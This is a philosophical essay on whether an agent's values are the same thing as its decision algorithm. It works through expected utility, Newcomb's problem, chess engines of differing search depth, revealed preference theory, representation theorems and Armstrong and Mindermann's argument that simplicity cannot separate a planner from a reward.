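# Whether an Agent's Values Are the Algorithm It Uses to Choose

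## What values, policies and decision procedures are

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, among the acts open to it. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. People usually explain what an agent does by citing a belief and a want. For example, Anna takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and she wants to stay dry. Her belief and her want are distinct, and presumably some process in her head uses both to reach the decision to take the umbrella.

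Some writers on decision theory reject that division. They hold that an agent is the way it decides, and that its values are nothing beyond the procedure that selects its acts. Their opponents treat values as one part of the procedure, which an agent could keep while the rest changed. It is hard to judge between these views without first defining some terms, since "values", "procedure" and even "decision theory" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

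### Policy, algorithm and mechanism

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent at three levels, which also work for people. The *policy* is the function from everything the agent might observe to what it would then do. The *decision algorithm* is the procedure that computes the policy. The *mechanism* is the physical thing that runs the algorithm, such as a brain, or a circuit board with its sensors and motors.

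Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. It detects which square it is in and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right or suck. One simple policy depends only on the latest observation:

| Latest observation | Act |
|---|---|
| In A, clean | Move right |
| In A, dirty | Suck |
| In B, clean | Move left |
| In B, dirty | Suck |

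A programmer could build this cleaner with a table that has a row for every possible history of observations. The program would add each new observation to the history and look up the matching row. With four possible observations, a table covering histories of up to ten observations needs about 1.4 million rows. Russell and Norvig also give a three-line program that keeps no history. It sucks if the square is dirty, and otherwise moves right from A or left from B. Until the history outgrows the table, both programs respond to every sequence of observations with the same acts, so they are different algorithms for the same policy.

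Two agents with the same algorithm must have the same policy, but two agents with the same policy can use different algorithms. A policy also covers what an agent would do in situations that never arise. A vacuum-cleaning agent in a room that never gets dirty will never suck, but its policy still includes what it would do if dirt appeared.

People disagree about when two programs count as the same algorithm, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition can capture the idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 48 and 18. One version of the method divides and keeps the remainders. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Another version only subtracts the smaller number from the larger,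 and passes through 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Blass and colleagues regard it as debatable whether this is the same algorithm with the division spelled out or a different one. They add that the difference disappears on a very simple machine, where the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly.

Neither matching input and output nor matching code is a good test of whether two programs implement the same algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, notes that the first test is too coarse, because it counts an efficient search and an exhaustive one as the same algorithm. The second is too fine, because adding a comment to a program would produce a new algorithm. He proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer, but states a theorem that for most functions of interest no program could even estimate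 that distance. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, calls whether two programs implement the same algorithm "really a subjective decision".

Anyone who holds that values are the algorithm needs to say when two programs count as the same algorithm. If they count as the same whenever they choose the same actions in the same situations, the view amounts to saying that values are the policy. If they count as the same only when their source code is identical, a programmer who adds a comment to the code changes what the agent values, which is implausible.

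A similar difficulty arises one level down, between algorithm and mechanism. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Their designs may differ, but if both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a harder case, quoted in the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. A foreign calculator shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and none where an ordinary one shows a minus. If the sign means the same there as here, the device computes the sum and then negates it. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the device simply adds, and only the notation is unusual. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a physical object runs depends on how people interpret its outputs. This worry has less force where the outputs are acts, since changing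 the notation can't turn moving left into moving right, but it does seem to apply to the intermediate steps.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists mostly describe an agent's values in terms of its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats these as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "she prefers this to that". A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes it prefers. Modern theorists take the preferences as basic and construct the numbers to fit them, so a utility of 5 does not mean five units of pleasure. A *credence* is a degree of belief, represented as a probability.

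Schwarz, in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his book *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She would like to pass and she would like to have fun. Her utilities, and her credences in passing or failing given each act, are these:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
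| Does not study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

The *expected utility* of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence. Multiply within each cell and add along the row:

Studying: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1

Not studying: (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6

So she should study. Only the relative sizes of the utilities matter here. Adding 8 to all four would make the totals 8.1 and 7.4, and studying would still win by the same margin.

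If she comes to think that she has a 0.4 chance of passing without any work, the expected utility of not studying rises to 0.8, and she goes out instead. She would also go out if her credences stayed the same but she minded failing a little less after a good time, so that the −2 became −1. The expected utility of not studying would then be 0.2, still above the 0.1 for studying. Her conduct changes in the same way in both cases, because of a belief in the first and a desire in the second. A third student might have the original numbers but get the multiplication wrong. People who deny that an agent's values are its algorithm have such cases in mind when they say that an act results from utilities, credences, a rule for combining them and a limited ability to apply the rule.

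Studying makes passing more likely, so it is natural to let the credence in passing vary with the act. But an act can also be evidence for an outcome without helping to cause it, and the table leaves open whether such evidence should count. A *decision theory*, a rule for which act is best given credences and utilities, has to answer this question, and rival theories answer it differently.

It also matters whether the utility function is part of the agent or a description that someone else applies to it. Russell and Norvig argue that, under some simple assumptions about the vacuum cleaner's world, no other agent has a higher expected score than the three-line vacuum program when each clean square earns one point at each of 1,000 time steps. The program's choices can therefore be described as maximizing expected points, although it contains no utilities. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson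 proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, which would leave only the outside description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and the psychological reading of "preference" now seems to dominate among economists and psychologists.

### Standards for choosing and ways of choosing

A *criterion of rightness* is a standard that a choice must meet to be correct. A *decision procedure* is a process for making choices. A person could accept the criterion "the right act is the one that produces the most happiness" while deciding nearly everything by habit. A person can also use a procedure, such as flipping a coin, without claiming anything about which choices are correct.

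"Causal decision theory" can refer to a criterion or a decision procedure. As a criterion, it holds that a choice is rational only if it would cause the best results in expectation. As a procedure, it involves working out what each act would cause and choosing the act with the best expected results. People who accept the criterion do not have to recommend the procedure, and sometimes they should not. For example, a lender who judges character well might refuse anyone who would repay only when it benefited them. For a borrower who needs the money, becoming someone who keeps her word without calculating is rational by the causal criterion, because it causes her to get the loan. But when the debt falls due and the lender cannot enforce it, repaying may well fail the same criterion. It is therefore rational, by that criterion, to become someone who sometimes chooses irrationally.

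Philosophers call such a criterion self-effacing. Many of them consider this coherent, since a standard can be correct even if aiming at it directly works badly. Critics of the causal criterion still count it against the theory. Much of the argument comes from people using the same term for different things. Academic philosophers who defend "causal decision theory" usually mean the criterion, while people who come to the subject from work on AI more often mean the procedure.

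The question about values concerns the agent's decision procedure, because a criterion is a standard for judging choices and not a part of the agent. If an agent's values are the way it decides, they are the way it actually decides, even if it would defend a different standard.

### Three claims about values and algorithms

The view that an agent's values are its decision algorithm has several versions, some stronger than others, and an argument for a weaker version does not establish a stronger one.

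- The *identity claim*: an agent's values are its decision algorithm.
- The *correspondence claim*: two agents differ in values exactly when they differ in decision algorithm.
- The *determination claim*: two agents with the same decision algorithm must have the same values.

"Decision algorithm" here must mean the whole procedure that leads from observations to acts, including the agent's credences and goals. Yudkowsky and Soares use "decision function" more narrowly, for a set of rules and methods that takes beliefs and goals as inputs and selects an action. A miser and a philanthropist could share a decision function and give it different goals, so all the claims under discussion would be false if "decision algorithm" had this narrower meaning.

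The identity claim implies the correspondence claim, because if values and algorithm are one thing, a difference in either is a difference in both. The correspondence claim implies the determination claim, which is half of it. But a perfect match between values and algorithms would not prove the identity claim. Two squares differ in area exactly when they differ in side length, yet an area is not a length. Nor does the determination claim imply the correspondence claim, since the algorithm might fix the values even if many algorithms had the same values. Similarly, two people born at the same moment must be the same age in years, but many people of the same age were born at different times.

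A single pair of agents can refute some or all of the claims, depending on what the pair has in common.

| A genuine case of | Identity | Correspondence | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different values | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Same values, different algorithms | Refuted | Refuted | Untouched |

Candidates for the lower row are easy to find. Suppose two people rank their holiday options by the same tastes, but one sorts the list by quicksort and the other by mergesort, which are Yanofsky's examples of different algorithms for one task. It is hard to argue that they want different things from a holiday. A defender of the correspondence claim will probably answer that quicksort and mergesort are the same algorithm for this purpose, which raises the problem of the coarse and fine tests again. Candidates for the upper row are more contentious. Two exact duplicates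 might each want the last slice of cake for itself. They run the same algorithm, but whether they want the same thing depends on whether "that I get the cake" names one object of desire or two.

One can also object to the claim that an agent's values are the algorithm it uses to choose without comparing two agents. If algorithms have a property that values could not have, the two are different things, however closely they match. For example, an algorithm takes a certain number of steps to finish, but it is odd to ask how many steps a fondness for one's children takes.

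Samuelson's proposal implies the determination claim. If choices settle preferences, then agents with the same policy have the same preferences, and agents with the same algorithm always have the same policy. But the proposal conflicts with the correspondence claim, because the big table and the three-line program are different algorithms with the same policy, so agents using them would have the same preferences. Anyone who thinks behaviour settles values must therefore accept the determination claim, which is the weakest, and reject the others, unless they also count algorithms as the same whenever their policies are.

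### Newcomb's problem

Much of the later argument relies on a story that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes.

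Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice. If it predicted that she would leave the transparent box behind, it put the million in the opaque box. Otherwise it left the opaque box empty. It was right in 99% of similar past forecasts. (Nozick gave no percentage and wrote only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the being's powers.) The predictor has now gone, and nothing the agent does will change what is in the boxes.

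| | The forecast was one box | The forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who would take only the opaque box are called one-boxers, and people who would take both are called two-boxers. Schwarz reports that philosophers have debated for more than fifty years which group is right, with no consensus in sight.

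By stipulation, the agent in the story wants as much money as possible and cares about nothing else that is relevant. A one-boxer and a two-boxer are both supposed to fit this description, and they can also agree about how reliable the predictor is. They still choose differently, so they cannot be running the same algorithm. If the correspondence claim is true, their values must also differ, so they cannot both fit the stipulation.

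## The argument that values are the decision algorithm

By stipulation, the one-boxer and the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem both want only money. Someone who thinks this is impossible needs a reason to believe that agents who decide differently must also want different things. The argument for that starts from the slogan that an agent is the way it decides. If that is all an agent is, its values must be part of the way it decides. The slogan comes from a dispute about agents that bargain with one another until they all pursue the same mixture of goals, where it served as a reminder that each agent's own values must still show up in its decisions.

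The wiki of LessWrong, a web forum where people have often discussed these questions, has defined preference in several ways. Under its first, behavioural definition, an entity prefers a state if it pushes reality into that state across many contexts, and not just by accident. A later version described preference as the sum total of an agent's goals and dispositions. It added that for an expected utility maximizer, preference should specify both the utility function and the *prior*, the agent's credences before it observes anything. Editors eventually replaced this with a more conventional definition in terms of attitudes towards objects.

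The wiki lists a prior under preference, which is surprising because most people would call it a belief. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, made a similar comparison on a discussion page there in 2012, writing that a utility function is like a prior in that the agent can't change it and it is part of the statement of the problem. This falls short of claiming that values are the decision algorithm. An expected utility maximizer has a prior, a utility function and a method of calculation, and neither Nesov nor the wiki lists the method.

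### Three premises

One can turn the slogan into an argument with three premises:

1. An agent's values are whatever gives its choices their direction.
2. Everything that gives its choices their direction lies in its decision algorithm.
3. Any change to the algorithm that alters its choices alters their direction.

The first two premises imply the determination claim. If the algorithm contains everything that directs an agent's choices, two agents with the same algorithm have the same values. The first and third imply that two agents have different values if their algorithms would lead them to choose differently in at least one situation.

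That is nearly the correspondence claim. But the argument doesn't cover agents with different algorithms and the same policy, such as the two vacuum-cleaning programs, so it reaches the full claim only if such algorithms count as the same. Even then, the identity claim needs a further step.

### Do beliefs give choices their direction?

Suppose a driver wants to reach the coast but follows a faulty map and ends up inland. Both his desire and the map affected where he went. If the first premise covers everything that affects which way he turns, his belief in the map is one of his values. If it covers only what he is trying to reach, his belief is not one of his values, but then neither is much of the algorithm he uses to choose.

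A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the driver got his belief from an observation, by looking at the map. His algorithm includes how he would respond to any map. A second driver with the same algorithm and an accurate map would reach the coast, and the two differ only in what they have observed. So the first premise seems to turn priors into values, though it doesn't do this to every belief.

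Suppose two gamblers see a coin for the first time. One starts with a credence of 0.6 in heads and the other with 0.4, so they bet on opposite sides. It is natural to say that both want to win money and that they disagree about the coin, but the broad reading of the first premise implies that they want different things.

One argument for the broad reading is that credence and utility are harder to separate than they seem. Wei Dai, in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, credits Nesov with the observation that whenever a credence function and a utility function represent someone's preferences, two probability functions can also represent them. The second probability function is each possible world's credence multiplied by its utility (assuming all utilities are positive), rescaled so that the results add up to 1. For two worlds with credences of 0.5 each and utilities of 1 and 3, the products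 are 0.5 and 1.5, which become 0.25 and 0.75. Dividing these by the original credences gives 0.5 and 1.5, which recovers the utilities up to scale. One can also mix the two probability functions until it is unclear which contains the beliefs.

Dai presents this as a puzzle and doesn't conclude that beliefs are values. He points out that the split between beliefs and values matters in practice. For example, under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would work out what an idealized humanity would want, partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones while treating their values with much more respect. If there is no fact about which is which, it is unclear what the AI should replace. Dai also suggests why humans might have the particular split they do. People with a common prior can share only their conclusions, whereas people with different priors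 would also have to share all their evidence.

Because the functions can be mixed, a table of preferences doesn't determine a single split between beliefs and desires. This doesn't show that beliefs and desires play the same role in an agent. If the two gamblers watch the coin land a thousand times, their credences will probably move close together, but a gambler who wants to win and one who wants to lose would still want different things however many tosses they saw. A defender can still call the prior a value, but this uses the word more broadly than most people do. It would be a mistake to accept the first premise in the broad sense and then read the conclusion in the ordinary one.

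### Does everything that directs choices lie in the algorithm?

The second premise is the safest of the three. A current that carries a swimmer out to sea is not a counterexample, because it doesn't direct her choices. Neither is a butler who does whatever his employer wants. The employer's wishes do direct what he does, but he observes them as instructions, and the disposition to follow them is his own.

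The premise is safe largely because "decision algorithm" is so broad here that it is hard to see what could direct an agent's choices from outside it. For the same reason, the premise does little to settle the dispute, since people who think values are one component of the algorithm also think values are inside it.

### Two chess engines

Opponents have most reason to reject the third premise. A simple chess engine considers its possible moves, the replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores each resulting position and chooses the move that leads to the best score, assuming that its opponent also plays well. Suppose that two engines score positions in the same way, counting a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9, but one considers only its own next move and the other also considers the opponent's reply.

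In one position, the engine's queen could take a pawn, but the opponent could then take the queen. The engine could instead make a quiet move, after which neither side could take anything.

| Score for the engine | Queen takes pawn | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| After its own move | +1 | 0 |
| After the opponent's best reply | −8 | 0 |

The shallow engine takes the pawn, and the deeper one makes the quiet move. The change in search depth changed the choice, so the third premise implies that it also changed the direction and that the engines have different values. But both engines use the same scoring rule, which ranks the result of the quiet move above the result of the capture. Once the shallow engine has lost its queen, it scores the position at −8.

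A third engine searches as deeply as the second but reverses the sign of every score, so it plays to lose material. It values the capture at +8 and the quiet move at 0, so it takes the pawn. This is the same move the first engine makes, because the first engine plays to win but plays badly. The second engine also plays to win, yet it makes a different move. This is only one position, and the first and third engines would choose differently in others. But the first two engines seem clearly alike in some important way that the third is not, and the obvious way to describe this is that they have the same goal.

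Defenders of the third premise can reply in several ways. They can insist that the first two engines do have different values. On this account the shallow one has the goal of maximizing its score one move ahead, which it achieves perfectly. This fits its moves, but the cost is high. It implies that a programmer who improves an engine's search gives it a new goal, and that no engine ever becomes better at pursuing the goal it already had. (It also makes it difficult to say that the shallow engine made a mistake.)

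Another reply is that an agent's values are what its algorithm would choose if it could search without limit. On this view, an agent computes its strategy from its preferences, and more computation yields better strategies. This gives the right answer about the engines, since with unlimited search the first two would choose alike and the third would not. But it abandons the third premise, because the first two engines have the same values even though their actual algorithms differ in ways that alter their choices.

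A defender might also deny that search depth belongs to the algorithm. Many engines search until a clock runs out, so the same program will look further ahead on a faster computer. One could treat the time available as something the program observes, in which case copies on fast and slow computers have the same algorithm and the same values. This works only for engines with clocks, because other engines have their search depth written into the code as a number. It would also be odd if two engines that play to win had the same values when a clock limits their search but different values when a number in the code does.

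The strongest reply is that how long an agent thinks can itself reflect what it values, though this applies to people more than to engines. Someone who buys the first kettle he sees probably doesn't care much about kettles, and how little he thinks about the choice is evidence of that. But the reply covers only cases where the agent could have thought for longer. It doesn't cover the shallow engine, which doesn't stop early in order to do something it values more.

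The same difficulty arises in a formal model that otherwise fits the slogan. Let A be the act an agent actually performs, and U the utility that actually results. The agent has a definition of each. A is defined by the agent's own program, and the definition of U covers both how the world works and how good the results are. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000", and when its time runs out, it performs the act for which it has proved the highest utility. In a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it might prove that if it takes one box, it gets the million, because its program determines both its act and the prediction.

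In this model the agent is the definition of A, and its preference is the definition of U. Preference is broader here than an ordinary utility function because it includes facts about the world, which agrees with the wiki's inclusion of the prior. But preference isn't the agent's program. Two agents could have the same definition of U but different time limits on their search for proofs. The one with less time might never find the proof that supports the better act, just as the shallow engine's search never reaches the loss of its queen.

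### Preferences defined by choices

Some economists have a more radical reason to reject the distinction between what an agent wants and how it chooses. According to *revealed preference theory*, which grew out of Samuelson's proposal, preferences are simply patterns in choices. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she would choose X from some menu that includes Y. These comparisons form a sensible ranking only if her choices are consistent. For example, the weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she chooses X when Y is available, she does not choose Y and reject X from another menu that includes both.

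Reasonable people break this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the basket or nothing. She politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices suggest that she prefers nothing to an apple and an apple to nothing, but her preferences are coherent because she likes apples and doesn't like to take the last piece of fruit.

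An economist can restore consistency by describing Erna's options as "take the last piece of fruit" and "take an apple and leave an orange". But her movements alone don't determine this description, which depends on what she takes herself to be choosing between. Thoma (2020) argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the theory's supporters must therefore allow a "limited mentalism" about the options an agent faces, but can still understand preference itself in terms of behaviour.

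According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice between two sweets might express a simple preference, but a choice of what to study at university depends on what a person believes each course will lead to and how much she wants those results. To explain that choice, we need her beliefs, her preferences over outcomes and some way of combining them. Mentalists, who hold that preferences are states of mind, also point out that people have preferences about things they can't choose between. For example, someone with a lottery ticket would rather win the first prize than the second, though she can't choose which one she wins.

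Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, counts Hausman and Amartya Sen among the theory's critics, but notes that it remains influential among economists and has recently gained new defenders among philosophers. One of them, Vredenburgh (2020), responds to two objections about explanation in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*. The first is that the theory's explanations are circular. If a preference for tea is only a pattern of choosing tea, it can't explain why someone chose tea. The second is that a science should, other things being equal, identify causes, and revealed preferences are not causes. Vredenburgh replies that both objections assume a mistaken view of explanation, and that a theory can explain by unifying many facts.

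Revealed preference theory only partly supports the claim that values are the decision algorithm. It supports the view that there is no need to look for values behind an agent's choices. But its behaviourist supporters deny that preferences cause choices, whereas a decision algorithm does cause them. Someone who holds that values are the algorithm therefore disagrees with these economists about what kind of thing a preference is. She also has an easier answer than they do to the charge of circularity, because a procedure can explain the choices it produces. But she loses that answer if she tries to gain the economists' support by identifying values with the pattern of choices instead.

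The chess case counts against the third premise even if mentalism is false. On functionalism, an intermediate position, a preference is whatever plays a certain role in an agent, such as evaluating options and motivating acts. A functionalist can say that the two engines that play to win have the same preference because the same scoring rule plays that role in both, without attributing conscious states to them.

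### What the representation theorems prove

Decision theorists often justify talk of utility with theorems that derive it from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one of the best known in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries with known probabilities, and its assumptions are roughly these:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
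- *Continuity*: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.
- *Independence*: her preference between two lotteries stays the same if we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

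The numbers come from the agent's preferences over lotteries. Suppose Anna would rather spend a week at the seaside than in the mountains, and a week in the mountains than at home. Let the seaside have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a lottery that gives her the seaside with probability 0.7 and home otherwise, the utility of the mountains is 0.7. The theorem guarantees that numbers found this way will fit the rest of her preferences. For example, a lottery with equal chances of the seaside and home has a utility of 0.5, so she will choose the mountains over it.

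The 0.7 is a record of the lotteries Anna would accept. It might correspond to some quantity in her brain, but the theorem is no reason to think so. A machine that stored a long list of pairs of lotteries, with the better one in each pair marked, could have exactly the same utility function without containing any number that stands for how good the mountains are. Schwarz notes that economists usually treat the expected utility principle as an implicit definition of utility. On that understanding, the theorem gives the conditions under which the definition works, but doesn't describe what happens inside the agent.

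In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem, which doesn't assume that the agent knows the probabilities. He derived both a single probability function and a utility function from the agent's preferences between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. The agent's preferences alone therefore appear to separate its beliefs from its values.

However, the separation assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose Anna is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If a pound is worth the same to her in any weather, her credence in rain must be 1/2. But if a pound is worth twice as much to her when it rains, because she needs a taxi, the same indifference means her credence in rain is 1/3, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

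Both theorems also assume that the agent's preferences are already consistent. The student who gets the multiplication wrong, or a chess engine that gives up its queen for a pawn, may well violate the axioms, and then the theorems don't apply. This limits their use to both sides, who often disagree most about agents like these. The theorems also don't show that a rational agent contains a utility function, as someone who thinks of values as a component might hope, or that it lacks one.

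### Values as a component

Chess engines fit the rival view that values are only one part of the algorithm. A programmer can make an engine play to lose by reversing the signs in its scoring rule, without changing the search.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Descriptive vs. specifiable values*, explains why this kind of change matters. We might say that an agent has certain values because this is a compact description of what it does. Such a description can be useful, for instance to someone who wants to help the agent, but we may not be able to learn from it what gave the agent those values, when it would keep them, or how to change them so that the agent pushes the world in some other specific direction. If the values are "specifiable", we can answer such questions. The clearest case is an agent that contains a utility function as a separate box and searches for acts that lead to high scores.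 We could make it pursue a different kind of world by changing the function to give that kind of world a high score.

Whether an agent has such a component depends on how it works. A table that lists the right move for every chess position could have the same policy as an engine with a scoring rule, and we could truthfully describe both as playing to win. Someone could make the engine play to lose by reversing the sign of its scoring rule, but would have to rewrite nearly every row of the table to do the same. The identity claim is most plausible for agents like the table, because no smaller part of it could be called its values.

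Humans seem to be somewhere in between. Benson-Tilsen says they have no clear value component, only many built-in influences on behaviour that don't fully amount to what people call their values. He adds that even the utility box is less straightforward than it looks, because it needs a fixed set of possible worlds to score. An agent has to learn what is possible, and doing so might change its values.

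The discussion beneath *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* shows how hard it can be to find values as a component of an animal. Someone hurts a dog whenever it barks, and it stops barking. One commenter says that the dog's values haven't changed and it has merely learned that barking leads to pain. Another doubts that the dog represents anything so abstract. The experience may just have weakened the connections that lead to barking, in which case it is unclear whether a belief or a value changed. The first commenter replies that nobody expects to find a utility function by cutting open an animal, and that utility is useful as a model of what animals do. This may be right, but it defends values only as a description of behavior.

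Gordon Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, instead treats values as the inputs to the process that generates decisions, and preferences as statistical regularities we can observe in an agent's acts. Preferences are therefore mostly effects of decisions rather than causes, although an agent that notices its own preferences may take them into account. Worley's best guess is that the relevant input in humans is valence, roughly how good or bad something feels. He thinks the brain may produce valence by minimizing errors in its predictions. If so, what people value is partly a question for neuroscience.

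This separates values from the rest of the algorithm, but "inputs" is too broad. The sight of dirt is an input that determines what a vacuum cleaner does, but it isn't one of the cleaner's values. A commenter on Worley's agenda makes the related objection that preferences belong to a description of people as agents, while the inputs to a brain process belong to a lower level of description, so those inputs shouldn't all be given a loaded name like "values".

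There is also a philosophical case that values extend beyond any part of an agent that explicitly scores outcomes. Before people can compare their options, they have to divide the future into a manageable number of them. Imagine a man who grew up poor and is now rich. He sincerely says that he no longer cares what things cost, but when he plans a holiday he still begins by asking whether to go somewhere cheap or expensive, and he ends up in a dull hotel near a motorway. If he had asked whether to go somewhere quiet or lively, he would have chosen a cottage by a lake, which he would have liked more. His beliefs and tastes are the same in both cases, and only the way he divides up the possibilities is different.

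One could say that the man doesn't value thrift and simply has an old habit that gets in his way. This is right for some artificial agents. If an engineer first decides what a robot should achieve in a maze and then chooses the most useful way for it to represent the maze, the representation just reflects the goal. Human ways of dividing things up have other sources, including language, culture and past commitments, and people don't redesign them whenever their explicit values change. The man's habit reflects a concern that nobody could infer from his present tastes, so one might conclude that he still values thrift and is ambivalent. He could resolve the conflict by asking a different question when he plans his holidays, or by coming to endorse thrift again.

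This argument depends on human limitations. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, how an ideal agent divides up the possibilities doesn't affect how desirable an act is. It does make a difference for limited agents, but that difference need not be one of value, since a faulty map also affects where a driver goes without being one of the driver's values. Even if the man's habit does count as one of his values, that is because it embodies a concern for money. The shallow engine's search depth affects its moves without embodying a concern for anything, so counting the habit as a value doesn't support the third premise.

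## How the same behaviour fits different values

We can learn a chess engine's goal by reading its scoring rule, but we can't read a person's values directly. An observer sees what a person does and has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it. If she keeps doing something, she may like it, or she may dislike it and be unable to stop.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this problem precise by splitting a policy into two parts. The *reward* assigns a number to each act in each situation and represents what the person wants. The *planner* is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) fits a policy π if applying the planner to the reward gives that policy, so that p(R) = π.

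They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would teach the observer nothing. The only thing left to find out is how to divide the policy between planner and reward.

### Several accounts of one smoker

Suppose Maria never smokes when she is alone and always smokes at parties. Her friends say she would rather not smoke but gives in to company. We can write this as a reward of 1 for not smoking and 0 for smoking, with a planner that picks the act with the higher reward when she is alone and the lower reward at parties. The first row of the table shows this reward and planner, and the other rows show three more pairs that fit the same behaviour.

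| Planner | Alone, smokes | Alone, doesn't | Party, smokes | Party, doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward alone, the lowest at parties | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks the highest reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, Maria is perfectly rational and wants to do what she does. In the third, she wants nothing, and her behaviour is pure habit. In the last, she always does what she likes least. We can also reverse every sign in the first row and make the planner pick the lowest reward when she is alone and the highest at parties. She then loves smoking and mistakenly abstains when she is alone.

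Armstrong and Mindermann use the same recipes for any policy. They also point out that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner, since the planner can ignore the reward. Adding situations doesn't narrow down the pairs. If we learned what Maria would do at a party where everyone else had given up smoking, each row would get two more numbers, and all the pairs would still fit.

This matters to anyone who wants to help her. She would probably be grateful for an excuse to stay at home if her friends are right, but annoyed if the second row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to argue that a helper who can't rule out any reward always risks serious mistakes. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward on which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

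### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right account

Most of these accounts seem contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue in four steps that simplicity doesn't single out the account Maria's friends would give:

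1. Any pair that fits a policy already contains it, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can build each of the pairs in the last three rows from the policy. For example, the reward in the second row is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
3. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
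4. Two minus signs turn any pair into one with the opposite reward, so a pair and its opposite are almost equally simple.

Suppose the shortest program for Maria's policy, across all the situations she could face, is 10,000 bits long, and each of these operations takes 50 bits. Then any pair that fits must be at least about 9,950 bits long, and each of the three contrived pairs needs at most about 10,050.

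The argument assumes that the programming language can express the operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the operations never add more than a chosen number c to the complexity of a pair. Someone could design a language in which the friends' account is just "0" and every other account is enormously long, and no agreed definition excludes such languages. But the operations are things like changing a sign and finding the largest number in a list, which ordinary languages express briefly.

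This shows only that simplicity doesn't rule out the contrived pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the contrived ones. One of their reasons is that a reasonable pair must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details.

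They also argue that this information goes beyond what is in the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, many people have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

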